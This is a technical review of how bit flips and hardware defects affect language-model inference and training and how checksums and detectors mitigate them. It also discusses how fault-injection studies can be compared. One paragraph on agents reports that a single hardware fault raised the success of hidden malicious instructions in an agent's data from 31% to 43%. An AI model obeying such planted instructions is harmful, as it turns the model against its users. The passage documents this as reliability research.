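A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so one bit flip can change the rest of the answer. The new answer may still be correct, because the same answer can usually be worded in many ways. The results of fault-injection studies therefore depend heavily on what researchers count as a wrong answer. During training, an error in one step can also end up in the model's weights.

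### How an error stays in the context

The model processes the whole prompt in a single pass, called prefill, and produces the first token. It then generates the rest of the answer one token per pass. To avoid processing the earlier text again each time, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token in every layer. The part of GPU memory that holds them is called the KV cache. For each new token, the attention mechanism compares a third set of numbers, the query, with the stored keys to calculate how relevant each earlier token is. It then averages the stored values, weighted by relevance.

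A bit flip in the KV cache can affect every later token of the answer. An arithmetic error lasts for only one forward pass, unless it corrupts the values written to the cache or changes the chosen token. If the token changes, the model generates the rest of the answer from the wrong token.

In the tests that also ranked number formats, Huang and colleagues flipped single bits in three language models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters. They used 13 tasks and injected ten faults per question for each setting. The table shows the three models' average accuracy, in percent, on two of the tasks, by when the fault occurred.

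| Task and fault | No fault | Prefill | First token | Later token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions, wrong activation | 83.71 | 82.81 | 79.47 | 83.71 |
| Yes-or-no questions, wrong weight | 83.71 | 82.05 | 83.12 | 83.71 |
| Writing code, wrong activation | 42.43 | 40.18 | 38.48 | 41.99 |
| Writing code, wrong weight | 42.43 | 38.23 | 37.43 | 41.85 |

Faults injected after the first token had no effect on the yes-or-no questions because the first token is the answer. In code generation, wrong weights did more harm than wrong activations because the weights stay wrong while the model writes the whole program. The figures for later tokens probably understate the risk because some faults were injected after a short program had ended.

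Faults at a few tokens reduce accuracy much more than faults at the rest. On one school maths problem, Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at every fourth generation step. Faults at most of these steps left accuracy near 100%, but faults at two of them lowered it by up to ten percentage points. The team suspects that such steps produce the numbers used in the calculation.

Bit flips in the KV cache did little damage on average, lowering accuracy on a set of science questions by 0.23 to 0.78 points. But a cached error can affect more than one conversation, because many services put the same instructions before every user's question and store the keys and values for those instructions only once. Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped bits in such a shared block in *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026). In their earlier work, the effect had not faded after 100 requests.

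### Flips in GPU instructions

In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into GPU instructions so that they could capture crashes as well. They used an extended version of NVBitFI on an A100 and tested two sizes each of GPT2, Llama3.2 and Qwen3, with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. Each fault flipped one bit in a register that a randomly chosen instruction was about to read. The main campaign had 4,000 runs per model, with one to eight faults in each run. They counted any change in the generated tokens as a silent data corruption (SDC).

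With one fault, 21.7% of runs crashed or produced different text. With eight, 85.6% did. This is almost exactly what eight independent faults would give:

$$1-(1-0.217)^8 \approx 0.859$$

The steep rise is therefore no sign that the faults made each other worse.

Most of these failures were crashes. In a separate test with 3,000 single-fault runs per model, Chai and colleagues analysed 200 silent data corruptions (SDCs). If that is the total for all six models, about 1% of flips silently changed the text. Wrong numbers caused 89% of the SDCs and wrong memory addresses caused the other 11%. In one case, a flip turned 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷. In another, the GPU wrote a correct result to the wrong address.

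The bit position mattered far more for SDCs than for crashes. Chai and colleagues made 500 runs for each position they tested.

| Flipped bit | Crashes | SDCs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12 | 17% on average | below 1% |
| 16 to 28 | 17% to 33% | 0.3% to 1.15% |
| 30, the top exponent bit in FP32 | 18% to 30% | up to 24% |

Flipping a low bit changes a fraction only slightly but can make an address wrong, which explains why flips in even the lowest bits often caused crashes. The results by instruction type fit this explanation. Shifts, logic operations and address calculations were the most vulnerable, though they are rare in language models. Floating-point additions and tensor-core multiplications were among the least vulnerable. Faults in floating-point instructions still accounted for 59% of silent data corruptions (SDCs), while faults in integer instructions mainly caused crashes.

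The output layer, which scores every possible next token, was the most vulnerable part of the models. In the smaller Qwen3, more than 18% of the errors that reached this layer's output changed the text. The share was roughly 3% to 6% for attention and for the MLP, the block of layers that follows attention, and generally below 2% for normalisation.

It is less clear which layers are most sensitive. In the larger Llama3.2, Chai and colleagues found an error rate of almost 30% in the first layer and much more robust later layers, whereas Huang and colleagues found the last three or four blocks the most sensitive. Chai and colleagues made about 180 injections per layer (5,000 over 28 layers), so a single peak may rest on few errors. The two studies also injected different kinds of fault.

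Reliability shows no clear pattern with model size either. The larger model in each family had fewer failures per fault, but most of those failures were crashes. The larger GPT2 looks less vulnerable than the smaller one in the test by component but more vulnerable in the test by layer. Across three families and six tasks, the larger model was more reliable in only seven of 18 comparisons. The failure rate per fault also doesn't account for the extra computing a larger model does for each token.

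Chai and colleagues compared tasks using a single question or passage for each, because the injection tool is slow. School maths was among the most robust tasks, and some models still gave the right answer in about 60% of runs with eight faults. Results worsened fastest on a news summary and a passage of ordinary text. On the passage, GPT2's share of acceptable runs fell from 68.6% to below 10%. Chai and colleagues conclude that language modelling and long texts are more vulnerable than reasoning. But the summary and the passage were also the only tasks without a right-or-wrong answer, so the scoring may explain part of the difference.

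### Three verdicts on one faulty run

Exact match compares the answer with the golden run token by token. A task score checks whether the answer is right. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts a fixed text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1\,p_2 \cdots p_N}\right)^{1/N}$$

Here *p₁* to *p_N* are the probabilities that the model gives to the *N* tokens of the text, and a lower perplexity is better.

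Suppose a model is asked how many legs two spiders have, and its fault-free answer is "They have 16 legs". If each word is one token with a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. One fault halves the probability of "They", and the model writes "Two spiders have 16 legs". Another fault lowers the probability of "16" from 0.5 to 0.4, just below that of "18".

| Measure | "Two spiders have 16 legs" | "They have 18 legs" |
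|---|---|---|
| Exact match | failure | failure |
| Task score | correct | wrong |
| Perplexity of the original answer | 2.38 (up 19%) | 2.11 (up 6%) |

The first answer counts as an SDC under exact match, as unharmed under the task score, and as moderately degraded under perplexity. Perplexity rises more for the correct answer than for the wrong one, so ranking the two faults by perplexity puts them in the wrong order.

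Yamamoto and Matsuura measured how much the first two verdicts differ in practice. They flipped the top mantissa bit or the sign bit of 30 numbers in the shared cache of Qwen3-8B, which runs in bfloat16, and compared 188,340 pairs of answers. The table includes only mantissa-bit flips and only questions that the model answered correctly without a fault.

| Task | Answer changed | Answer became wrong | Harmful share of changes |
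|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Trivia | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |

Programming looks about 25 times as vulnerable as trivia when measured by exact match, but about equally vulnerable when measured by task score. This is because a program can be written in many ways and still pass its tests, while a different answer to a trivia question is usually a different fact. The task score also counted some acceptable answers as wrong, such as "Tamar River" where the expected answer was "Tamar". The researchers put the harmful share for trivia at 47% by their own reading.

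The harm from faults fell mostly on questions where the model was already unreliable. When the team asked each trivia question 16 times without a fault, the model answered only 11% of the questions wrong at least once, and those questions accounted for all the harm. An operator could therefore estimate the risk for its own traffic without injecting any faults. The results don't cover the worst bit flips, because flipping the top exponent bit made the model's answers incoherent at two of the three places tested.

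Exact match also needs a strictly repeatable setup. Even without a fault, grouping the requests differently on the GPU changed 11% of the programming answers, but none of the changed answers became wrong.

Agents, language models that use software tools over several steps, need another definition of failure because they can notice and repair a mistake. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) ran agents 6,814 times, more than 4,300 of them with two flipped bits in one weight. Two models with 27 billion parameters recovered in about a quarter of the runs with malformed tool commands, but a third model recovered in only 3.3%. No model recovered when it repeated a single token until it reached the length limit.

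In a smart-home test, the main model's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.4%, while its average output length rose by 51%. Almost all the extra text came from a few runs stuck repeating a token, so a length check would catch many of the faults that add the most text. It would miss some dangerous faults, however. Rubey and colleagues replayed one fault that had made an agent obey malicious instructions hidden in its data. Across the whole test, the fault raised the success rate of such attacks from 31% to 43%, while the agent completed its normal tasks as well as before. The team picked this fault because it had already caused a failure, so the result shows that a random flip can have this effect, but not how often it does.

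### How one wrong gradient enters the weights

In each training step, the forward pass predicts the next tokens of some sample text, and the loss measures how wrong the predictions are. The backward pass calculates a gradient for every weight, a number that shows how the loss would change if the weight changed. The optimiser then adjusts the weights. AdamW, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient *g* and one of its square. With typical settings and some small terms left out, the update is

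$$m \leftarrow 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g \qquad v \leftarrow 0.999\,v + 0.001\,g^2 \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

where *w* is the weight and *η* the learning rate. Suppose a weight's gradient is always 1, so both averages are 1 and each step moves the weight by *η*. A fault then makes one gradient −1,000.

1. In that step, *m* falls to about −99 and *v* rises to about 1,001. The weight moves by 3.1*η* in the wrong direction, only about three times as far as in a normal step.
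2. Over the next few dozen steps, *m* returns to normal. By then the weight has moved about 30*η* in the wrong direction.
3. The other average, *v*, halves only about every 700 steps. After 1,000 steps the weight is still moving at about 5% of its normal speed, and after 5,000 steps at 36%.

The error soon fades from the first average but remains in the second, *v*, for thousands of steps. Later gradients can correct the misplaced weight, but slowly. If the wrong gradient is so large that *v* becomes infinite, the weight stops changing.

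Gradient clipping limits the damage from a fault by scaling all gradients down by the same factor when their combined size exceeds a threshold. However, one enormous gradient then shrinks the correct ones almost to nothing, which wastes most of that training step. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) point out in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that if the combined size is infinite, the scaling factor is zero, and each weight is updated only from its stored average of past gradients. When many GPUs pool their gradients, one faulty GPU can waste the work of all of them.

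### One-off errors in training

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated transient errors while training two small language models, with 124 and 135 million parameters. In 1% of the training steps, they flipped four bits in each of 100,000 numbers in the output of one component. They recorded how far the loss rose above that of a fault-free run, both at its peak and at the end.

Errors in the values and in the MLP caused the highest peaks in the loss, but it mostly recovered. Errors in the queries and keys barely affected the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. This is probably because attention converts the comparisons between queries and keys into attention weights that add up to one. A huge error in a key can't produce a huge output, but it can direct all the attention to the wrong token. The loss then stays almost normal while the model learns from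 the wrong context. The location of an error mattered much less in the backward pass.

"Lasting" here means only that a difference remained at the end of runs of 800 to 950 steps. Faults occurred throughout the runs, so that difference may include recent errors that would have faded later. A particle strike would also normally corrupt far fewer than the 100,000 numbers corrupted at once here.

Altenbernd and colleagues tested something closer to a one-off error by switching on a fault at step 500 of a 1,000-step training run and leaving it active for one to nine steps. The average final loss was 4.30 after one faulty step, the same as without a fault, and 4.35 after nine. Even a one-step fault is harsher than most soft errors because it could affect many instructions, so the result is fairly good evidence that training usually recovers from an isolated error.

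### Training on defective hardware

A defective chip can corrupt training again before the model has recovered. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) compared machines that a cloud operator had withdrawn from service with healthy ones. Most errors in individual computations and gradients were small, but the models still ended up with different weights, and in some cases the loss jumped. This is the most realistic evidence on defects, but the researchers couldn't choose where or when the errors occurred.

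Altenbernd and colleagues simulated an intermittent defect on a single GPU by flipping bits in the inputs of tensor-core instructions while training a model with 60 million parameters. Only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect on the final loss, and faults in the backward pass caused nearly all the harm. The loss after 1,000 steps was 7.38 with a fault in every step, 4.77 with a fault in one of every ten steps, 4.33 with one in 100, and the normal 4.30 with one in 1,000.

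The largest campaign studied permanent defects, including ones that appear only intermittently. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) simulated stuck-at faults in the RTL design of NVIDIA's H100 GPU and collected more than 6,000 error patterns. They replayed these patterns in 7,664 complete training runs of two small GPT-2 models. Each run used 16 GPUs, one of them faulty. The table shows the outcomes for the smaller model.

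| Format | Perplexity within 1% of normal | Perplexity changed by more | Training failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| Bfloat16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format and FP16 as the least, based on how widely perplexity varied. The order reverses if a failed run counts as the worst outcome, though an operator might still prefer a visible failure to a model that is worse without anyone noticing. Tyagi and colleagues attribute the failures to the narrower range of the lower-precision formats, but this can't be the whole explanation because bfloat16 has a wider range than FP16.

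Defects that corrupted at most 1% of training steps didn't measurably change the final perplexity. Above about 5%, the results got worse, and earlier faults did more damage than later ones. Errors in the weight gradients were mostly harmless, because the system averages these gradients over all 16 GPUs and the optimiser smooths them further. Errors in the forward pass, or in the gradients passed between layers, spread before any averaging.

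Some runs recovered from sudden jumps in the loss, while others drifted away from the fault-free weights without any jump. Runs of both kinds could end with nearly normal perplexity and still score lower on tests of reading and pronouns. A normal loss curve is therefore weak evidence that the hardware was working correctly.

### Checksums on matrix products

Checksums like the one in ByteDance's training system can also locate an error and correct it. Take this example:

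$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The columns of the first matrix add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying (4, 6) by the second matrix gives (62, 72), which must equal the column sums of the result. If a fault turns 50 into 58, the second column adds up to 80 instead of 72. A similar check on the rows shows that the second row's sum is also 8 too high. The error is therefore where that row and column meet, and subtracting 8 corrects it.

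For two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, the column check adds only about one multiplication for every 4,096 in the product. But it also has to read the numbers from memory again, which can take longer than the arithmetic.

The column check can miss a flip that happened before the multiplication. If the weight 8 has already become 9, the result has column sums of 62 and 78, and the predicted sums are also 62 and 78. Weight sums stored before the flip would reveal it.

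Huang and colleagues propose checking only layers that don't increase the amount of data, because errors there did the most harm. They estimate this would prevent 80% to 90% of the accuracy lost to faults while covering about 31% of the matrix work. They estimated the overhead from the number of operations instead of measuring running time. For cached text, Yamamoto and Matsuura recommend a checksum on each stored block. In their earlier tests, it caught all 120 injected flips with no false alarms and negligible slowdown.

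Altenbernd and colleagues report that Ma and colleagues had little success with checksums on real defective machines, probably because the faults lay outside the matrix units.

### Repeated computation and gradient monitoring

*ReaLM* (2025), a study of protection for language models, rates redundant circuits high for detection and low for hardware efficiency. Repeating only the critical part of the computation adds less overhead. Huang and colleagues generate the first token twice and start again if the two versions differ. This method caught 82.2% of the faults that lowered accuracy, and it delayed the first token by 3.37%. It can miss errors in the KV cache because both attempts read the same wrong numbers.

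During training, software can look for unusual gradients and repeat only the suspicious steps. In 2023, before most studies of faults in language models, He, Hutton and colleagues studied hardware failures in training and proposed returning to an earlier state whenever a gradient exceeded a fixed bound. Altenbernd and colleagues object that gradients in language models vary too much for a fixed bound, and that many unusual gradients do no harm.

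The researchers' own detector checks for jumps in the size of the weight updates, with jumps in the gradients as supporting evidence. They tested it with a fault about every 100 steps, each lasting up to five steps. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the faults raised the final loss from 3.26 to 3.34, and repeating the flagged steps brought it back to 3.26. The detector slowed training by about 1%. They switched the fault off during each repeat, which is realistic for a soft error but optimistic for a defective chip, where the fault could recur.

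Xia and colleagues compared several detectors while training Llama 3.2-1B with a fault injected in nearly every step. ATTNChecker, an earlier tool, uses checksums to protect attention. TrainSDC computes the queries and keys twice, monitors activations elsewhere for unusual changes in size, and rescales the gradients.

| Protection | Added time per step | Perplexity increase, 10 wrong numbers per fault | Perplexity increase, 100,000 wrong numbers |
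|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.04 | training failed |
| ATTNChecker | 7.65% | 4.07 | 25.40 |
| Update monitoring (Altenbernd and colleagues' method) | 12.10% | 2.49 | 1.25 |
| TrainSDC | 1.65% | none | 0.17 |

The reported losses imply a normal perplexity of roughly 230, which is high because the model had barely begun to learn, so an increase of 4 is less than 2%. The 12.1% overhead for update monitoring is far above the 1% that its inventors measured. They trained on much larger batches, so the fixed time that monitoring adds to each step was a smaller share of the total.

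TrainSDC did well but missed most of the small errors. When each fault produced ten wrong numbers, it detected only 43% of the errors in the forward pass. It detected every error in the queries and keys that it computes twice, and it gave one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps across two models.

Much of the benefit came from rescaling, which works without detecting a fault. The software multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵, which scales every gradient equally, and divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ before the update. A bfloat16 gradient of 2⁻²⁰ has the stored exponent 01101011, and flipping the fourth bit from the left makes the gradient 65,536 times too large. Rescaling changes the exponent to 01111010, so the same flip makes the gradient 65,536 times too small, which is much less harmful. Rescaling doesn't help against the worst flip, that of the first bit, because this bit is 0 in both exponents.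 With ten wrong numbers per fault, rescaling alone cut the perplexity increase from 4.04 to 0.07. With 100,000, it failed because some gradients became infinite, and training also needed the other two checks.

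## Comparing results across studies

In tests by Chai and colleagues, one injected fault made a language model crash or change its text in 21.7% of runs. A partly protected Ethos-U55 has about 0.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ silent errors per inference. These results are compatible because the first is the rate once a fault has occurred, while the second includes the tiny probability that a particle strikes during one inference. Many apparent disagreements between fault-injection studies have similar causes, though a few remain after accounting for them.

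### The studies side by side

| Study | Hardware | Level | Fault model | Cause | Injections | Failure | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2017 | Eyeriss, scaled up | software model of the chip | one bit in a latch or buffer | soft error | 3,000 per component | top label changes | share of flips, FIT |
| He and colleagues, FIdelity | NVDLA | software, checked against RTL | one flip-flop | soft error | 46 million | for YOLO, score changes by over 10% | FIT |
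| Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues, beam | K40 and V100 GPUs | real chip | neutron strikes | soft error | at least 24 hours per network | detection or label changes | share of SDCs |
| The same team, injection | V100 GPU | GPU instructions | one bit, one value or one warp | soft error | 2,000 per fault model and format | detection changes | share of faults |
| Tyagi and colleagues, Ethos-U55 | Ethos-U55 | RTL | one flip-flop | soft error | over 2 million per network | label changes or speech errors increase | SDCs per inference |
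| Tonetto and colleagues | Gemmini array | RTL for one block, software for the rest | one register bit | soft error | 42 million | top label changes | share of flips |
| Jia and colleagues | A100 GPU | tensor-core results | many values at once | soft error | 10 to 1,000 per run | accuracy falls | accuracy |
| Schmedding and colleagues | OpenPilot in a simulator | stored weights | two bits of one weight | memory error | 1,000 | hazard or collision | share of drives |
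| *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* | two GPU cores | gates | stuck wire | permanent defect | 53,000 with a visible effect | any output value differs | share of wrong values |
| Chai and colleagues | A100 GPU | GPU instructions | one to eight register bits | soft error | 4,000 per model | any token changes, or a crash | share of runs |
| Tyagi and colleagues, LLM-PRISM | H100 GPU | RTL error patterns replayed in training | stuck-at | lasting defect | 7,664 training runs | perplexity moves by over 1%, or training fails | share of runs |

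No two of these studies match in every column. Li and colleagues and Tonetto and colleagues come closest, since both flip one bit in the hardware and count changes in the top label. Some of their results are similar, such as 0.32% for AlexNet in FP16 and 0.34% for ResNet50 in INT8. This is probably a coincidence, because the first figure covers latches in floating-point arithmetic units and the second covers the registers of an integer array, including some control bits.

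### Propagation probabilities gathered in 2025

In their retrospective, Li and colleagues collected estimates of the probability that one transient error changes an image network's output. The table groups these estimates by study. A neuron output is one number in a layer's output.

| Origin | Network | Format | Injection point | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2017 | NiN | FP32 / FP16 | flip-flops and SRAM | 0.0162 / 0.0028 |
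| Li and colleagues, 2017 | AlexNet | FP32 / FP16 | flip-flops and SRAM | 0.0038 / 0.0032 |
| PyTorchFI | AlexNet | INT8 | neuron output | 0.008 |
| PyTorchFI | ShuffleNet / SqueezeNet | INT8 | neuron output | 0.007 / 0.0035 |
| PyTorchFI | GoogLeNet / ResNet50 | INT8 | neuron output | 0.003 / 0.0025 |
| PyTorchFI | VGG19 | INT8 | neuron output | 0.0015 |
| BinFI | VGG16 | 32-bit fixed | neuron output | 0.0104 |
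| BinFI | AlexNet, 10 classes | 32-bit fixed | neuron output | 0.0032 |
| BinFI | VGG11, traffic signs | 32-bit fixed | neuron output | 0.001 |
| BinFI | Dave / Comma.ai, steering | 32-bit fixed | neuron output | 0.0012 / 0.00092 |
| Lotfi and colleagues | NVIDIA DriveWorks model | not stated | flip-flops and SRAM | "very low" |

Li and colleagues caution that the studies used different fault models and number formats. They still conclude that neural networks are naturally resilient, because only a small share of errors reaches the output. Each error is indeed unlikely to reach the output, but a chip's failure rate also depends on how often errors occur.

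The best comparison between networks is among the six INT8 ones, because they share a number format, an injection point and a set of test photographs. Among these, AlexNet is about five times as vulnerable as VGG19.

Comparisons between the groups are much less reliable. AlexNet's probability is 2.5 times as high in INT8 as in FP16, although INT8 usually tolerates bit flips better. The difference in injection point probably explains this, since a wrong neuron output spreads further than a flip inside an arithmetic unit. AlexNet's two floating-point values can't be ranked because they differ by 0.06 percentage points and the retrospective's error bars are at least 0.11 points.

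The label "flip-flops and SRAM" also seems too broad for the 2017 rows. The original paper's buffer results were for a 16-bit fixed-point format, and the floating-point probabilities in these rows fit its results for datapath latches alone. NiN's probability is 5.8 times as high in FP32 as in FP16. FP32 needs twice as many latch bits, so its FIT rate should be about 11.6 times as high, which is close to the 12.5-fold difference between the published latch rates of 0.10 and 0.008 FIT. The rows therefore appear to leave out the buffers, which caused most of the failures in that study.

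The fixed-point rows are harder to compare because "32-bit fixed" doesn't fully define a format. In the 2017 tests on AlexNet, results for two such formats differed by a factor of 240. The steering results also conflict with the tests of Ranger, which three of BinFI's four researchers carried out. In those tests, the unprotected networks had SDC rates of 20.42% for Dave and 24.98% for Comma.ai, about 170 and 270 times the probabilities in the 2025 table. Different limits for an acceptable steering error could explain part of the gap, but are unlikely to explain all of it. It would be safer to check the raw data before calculating a failure rate for these networks.

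### Choices that change the result

Two studies of the same chip can report very different figures if one counts errors per bit flip and the other counts upsets per hour of operation. Flips in some blocks of the Ethos-U55 cause errors 30% to 40% of the time, but a version with 30,000 flip-flops would have a total raw upset rate of only about 0.18 FIT (upsets per billion hours). The share of silent data corruptions (SDCs) that are critical can also mislead. With ECC on, this share rose from 8% to 61% for YOLOv1, mainly because there were fewer harmless errors.

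Omitting a hardware structure from a study can change the results more than any detail of how faults are injected. In *Thales*, the predicted accuracy loss for AlexNet was 0.7% with software injection and 11.4% with the method that included global control. The second method's pessimistic assumption about control faults probably exaggerates the gap.

Of 2,400 random flips in NVIDIA's driving software, 1.9% changed a steering, throttle or brake command, but none caused a hazard. A study could report either 1.9% or zero as "the failure rate". Studies can also define the same established term differently. *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) labels its results SDC-1, the 2017 term for a changed top label, but also counts any change in confidence of more than 5%.

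Differences in the number of faults per run are easier to correct for, at least when the faults act independently. In Chai and colleagues' study, the share of runs that failed rose from 21.7% with one fault to 85.6% with eight, as expected for independent faults. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026), a study of a chip for a particle physics experiment, criticises tests with one fault per inference because faults accumulate in real operation. In a car, faults would accumulate mainly in stored weights, because most flip-flops take in a new value long before the next strike.

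Faults injected at chosen locations give much higher figures than random ones. OpenPilot had hazards in 2.6% of runs with random weight faults and in 22.7% when Schmedding and colleagues targeted the 50 most important weights. Choosing which registers to test has a similar effect. Jonckers and colleagues injected faults into critical flip-flops along the arithmetic pipeline, so their highest share, 30% for the accumulator, applies to one kind of register, not to the average flip-flop on the chip.

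Permanent faults can reverse the ranking of layers by risk. Li and colleagues found that soft errors were riskiest in the fully connected layers. Ruospo and colleagues held weight bits at 0 or 1 in a small digit classifier and found about 50% more harmful faults in the convolutional layers than in the fully connected ones. They suggest that a lasting fault in an early layer disrupts the whole process of extracting features. However, their test used only 37 images, and the two studies also differ in network and injection point.

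The choice of test images can affect a study's results more than all the factors above. In software fault-injection tests on vision transformers, 1.49% of faults changed the classification of images that the model had classified with high confidence, compared with 51.3% for those it had classified with low confidence.

### Why software injection looks both too harsh and too mild

Faults in layer outputs did more damage than faults in tensor-core instructions, which suggests that software injection overstates the damage from soft errors. But single bit flips in GPU instructions were critical in only 2.9% of cases for YOLOv3 in FP32, while 27% of the silent data corruptions (SDCs) in the neutron beam were critical, which suggests that injection understates the damage. Both findings can be correct because each compares a method with a different reference.

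Faults injected into a datapath register generally do less damage than faults injected into a finished layer output, because the hardware masks some errors. Tonetto and colleagues therefore use two terms. The program vulnerability factor, which they measured with software injection, accounts only for masking in software. The architectural vulnerability factor, which they measured with RTL injection, also accounts for masking in hardware.

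The damage increases again when a neutron beam exposes the whole chip instead of the datapath alone, because schedulers and other control circuits can then fail. Neither of the two instruction-level methods injects faults into these circuits directly.

A rough calculation shows how the two effects can balance. On average, 2.98% of Tonetto and colleagues' software flips were critical, compared with 0.55% of their flips in the array. Suppose that 11.3% of a chip's flip-flops belong to global control, as in NVDLA, and that a share *q* of the flips there are critical. Software injection then gives the right average if

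$$0.887 \times 0.55\% + 0.113\,q = 2.98\%$$

which makes *q* about 22%. If control faults are less harmful than that, software injection overestimates the danger, and if they are more harmful, it underestimates it.

The RTL tests of NVDLA suggest a value very close to this. If He and colleagues sampled the flip-flops evenly, about 6,800 of their 60,000 faults hit global control. Of these, 1,628 had an effect, and roughly nine in ten of those would have spoiled the network's answer, which again gives about 22%. This calculation shows that a modest change in the control logic can turn an overestimate into an underestimate, but it mixes two chips and leaves out buffers, so it is not evidence that software injection is accurate. Even if its average were right, software injection would still rank networks wrongly and miss most crashes.

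The published correction factors can't simply be multiplied together, because they compare different quantities. The tensor-core study's factor of 20 to 200 compares how many faults it takes to cause similar damage, while the beam study's factor of 8.66 compares shares of critical errors.

Injecting faults into a network's weights can understate the effects of permanent hardware faults. Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening*, tested three image classifiers with and without protection. They flipped single bits in the weights and, separately, held bits in a GPU's registers and arithmetic units at 0 or 1. At most 10% of the weight faults were critical, compared with up to 31% of the hardware faults. Because a stuck register bit lasts, one hardware fault has the effect of many software faults.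 The weight faults caused no crashes or hangs, while up to 47.5% of the register faults did.

The two injection methods also gave different results for three protection techniques on ResNet18. Software injection showed almost no effect from any of them, while instruction-level injection showed that two, Ranger and another clipping technique called Adaptive Clipper, increased the share of critical errors. These were permanent faults, so the result doesn't show that Ranger makes soft errors worse. But Ranger's large gains were measured with software injection, so they need to be tested with a method closer to the hardware.

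Instruction-level fault injection takes longer than software fault injection. One instruction-level campaign ran for about 96 hours on a single workstation GPU, while a software campaign took about three hours on a more powerful cluster.

### What the reviews count and criticise

For *Resilience of deep learning applications*, Bolchini, Cassano and Miele (2024) searched for papers published between January 2019 and March 2024. Of the 2,165 search results, 220 were eligible, and they classified 76 that made new technical contributions. The totals below come from adding up the entries in their classification.

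| Feature | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Covers transient faults | 57 of 76 | 75% |
| Covers permanent faults | 27 of 76 | 36% |
| Works only at application level | 37 of 76 | 49% |
| Releases its software | 14 of 76 | 18% |
| Reproducible, in the reviewers' judgement | 21 of 76 | 28% |
| Uses radiation tests | 6 of the 55 that analyse resilience | 11% |

Half of the papers work only with the network's numbers and operations, without modelling the hardware. The review labels another 16 of the 55 analysis papers as emulating faults on hardware, but its labels aren't always consistent. One of the 16 is Saca-FI, which the review's text describes as a simulator.

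Most of the released software consists of injection tools. Of the 21 papers that only propose a protection method, just two released their software, which makes it hard for others to test the claimed benefit. The reviewers excluded work specific to vision transformers and chose papers of general interest, so these shares don't describe the whole field. They also meant to leave out papers that deal only with weights in memory that ECC would normally protect, but 18 of the 76 papers corrupt only stored parameters such as weights.

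Bolchini and colleagues say that researchers use so many different measures that comparing results is difficult. They want every study to report at least one common measure as well as its own. They also note that papers on protection often compare a new method only with an unprotected network, not with existing methods, and propose a shared set of benchmarks.

*A Systematic Literature Review on Hardware Reliability Assessment Methods* (Ahmadilivani, Taheri and colleagues, 2023) found that most studies use fault injection, and that the alternatives are mathematical analysis and mixed methods. According to the summary in *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger*, the review covers 139 papers and finds that they concentrate on silent errors and neglect crashes, hangs and control logic. The same summary describes tests in which designs with a lot of control flow mostly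 timed out, while heavily pipelined ones mostly produced a single wrong output. A study that counts only silent errors will therefore make designs with a lot of control flow look safer than they are.

Ruospo and colleagues are more doubtful that results can be transferred at all. In their view, software fault models aren't very accurate, and even PyTorch and TensorFlow can give different results because their arithmetic differs slightly. Flipping many bits at once doesn't solve the problem, because the number of possible patterns is practically unlimited and researchers have no statistical basis for choosing among them. Patterns measured on real hardware are more realistic, but they depend on the chip and on how it schedules the work. Ruospo and colleagues conclude that researchers must analyse each network separately, and that even updating its weights could change the result.

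This objection is strong when applied to reusing a study's percentages, but weaker when applied to reusing its explanations. Ruospo and colleagues themselves found that all the harmful faults in their FP32 networks were in exponent bits, as other studies had found with different networks and hardware.

Results from tests on physical hardware don't always transfer between devices. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) points out that fault rates from FPGA prototypes don't apply directly to finished accelerator chips, because researchers have to use different methods to induce faults in each.

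### What a study has to report

To convert a result into another study's terms, a reader needs at least the following:

- the fault model, including how many bits change and how long the error lasts
- the structures tested, their size in bits, any protection, and the structures left out
- the way the researchers chose fault sites, with sampling weights if some were more likely than others
- the number of injections and the count of each outcome, including crashes and hangs
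- the exact test for a failure
- the network, its number format, the images or prompts, and the running time
- the raw upset rate, or the particle count and natural flux for a beam test

With these figures, the conversion from a share of flips to a rate per inference is short:

$$\text{SDCs per inference} = \frac{p \times B \times r \times t}{3.6\times10^{12}}$$

Here *p* is the share of flips that cause an SDC, *B* the number of bits, *r* the raw rate in FIT per bit and *t* the running time in seconds. The divisor is the number of seconds in a billion hours.

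The 2025 table gives a share of 0.0028 for NiN in FP16. Converting this to the unit used in the Ethos-U55 study requires the number of bits, which isn't in the table but can be worked out from the 2017 paper's failure rate.

1. The 2017 paper gives 0.008 FIT for the latches. Dividing by 0.0028 gives a raw rate of about 2.9 FIT.
2. That study assumed 20.49 FIT per megabit, so the latches hold about 0.14 megabits, or 146,000 bits. This is 109 bits for each of the 1,344 processing engines, a plausible size for a unit that multiplies 16-bit numbers.
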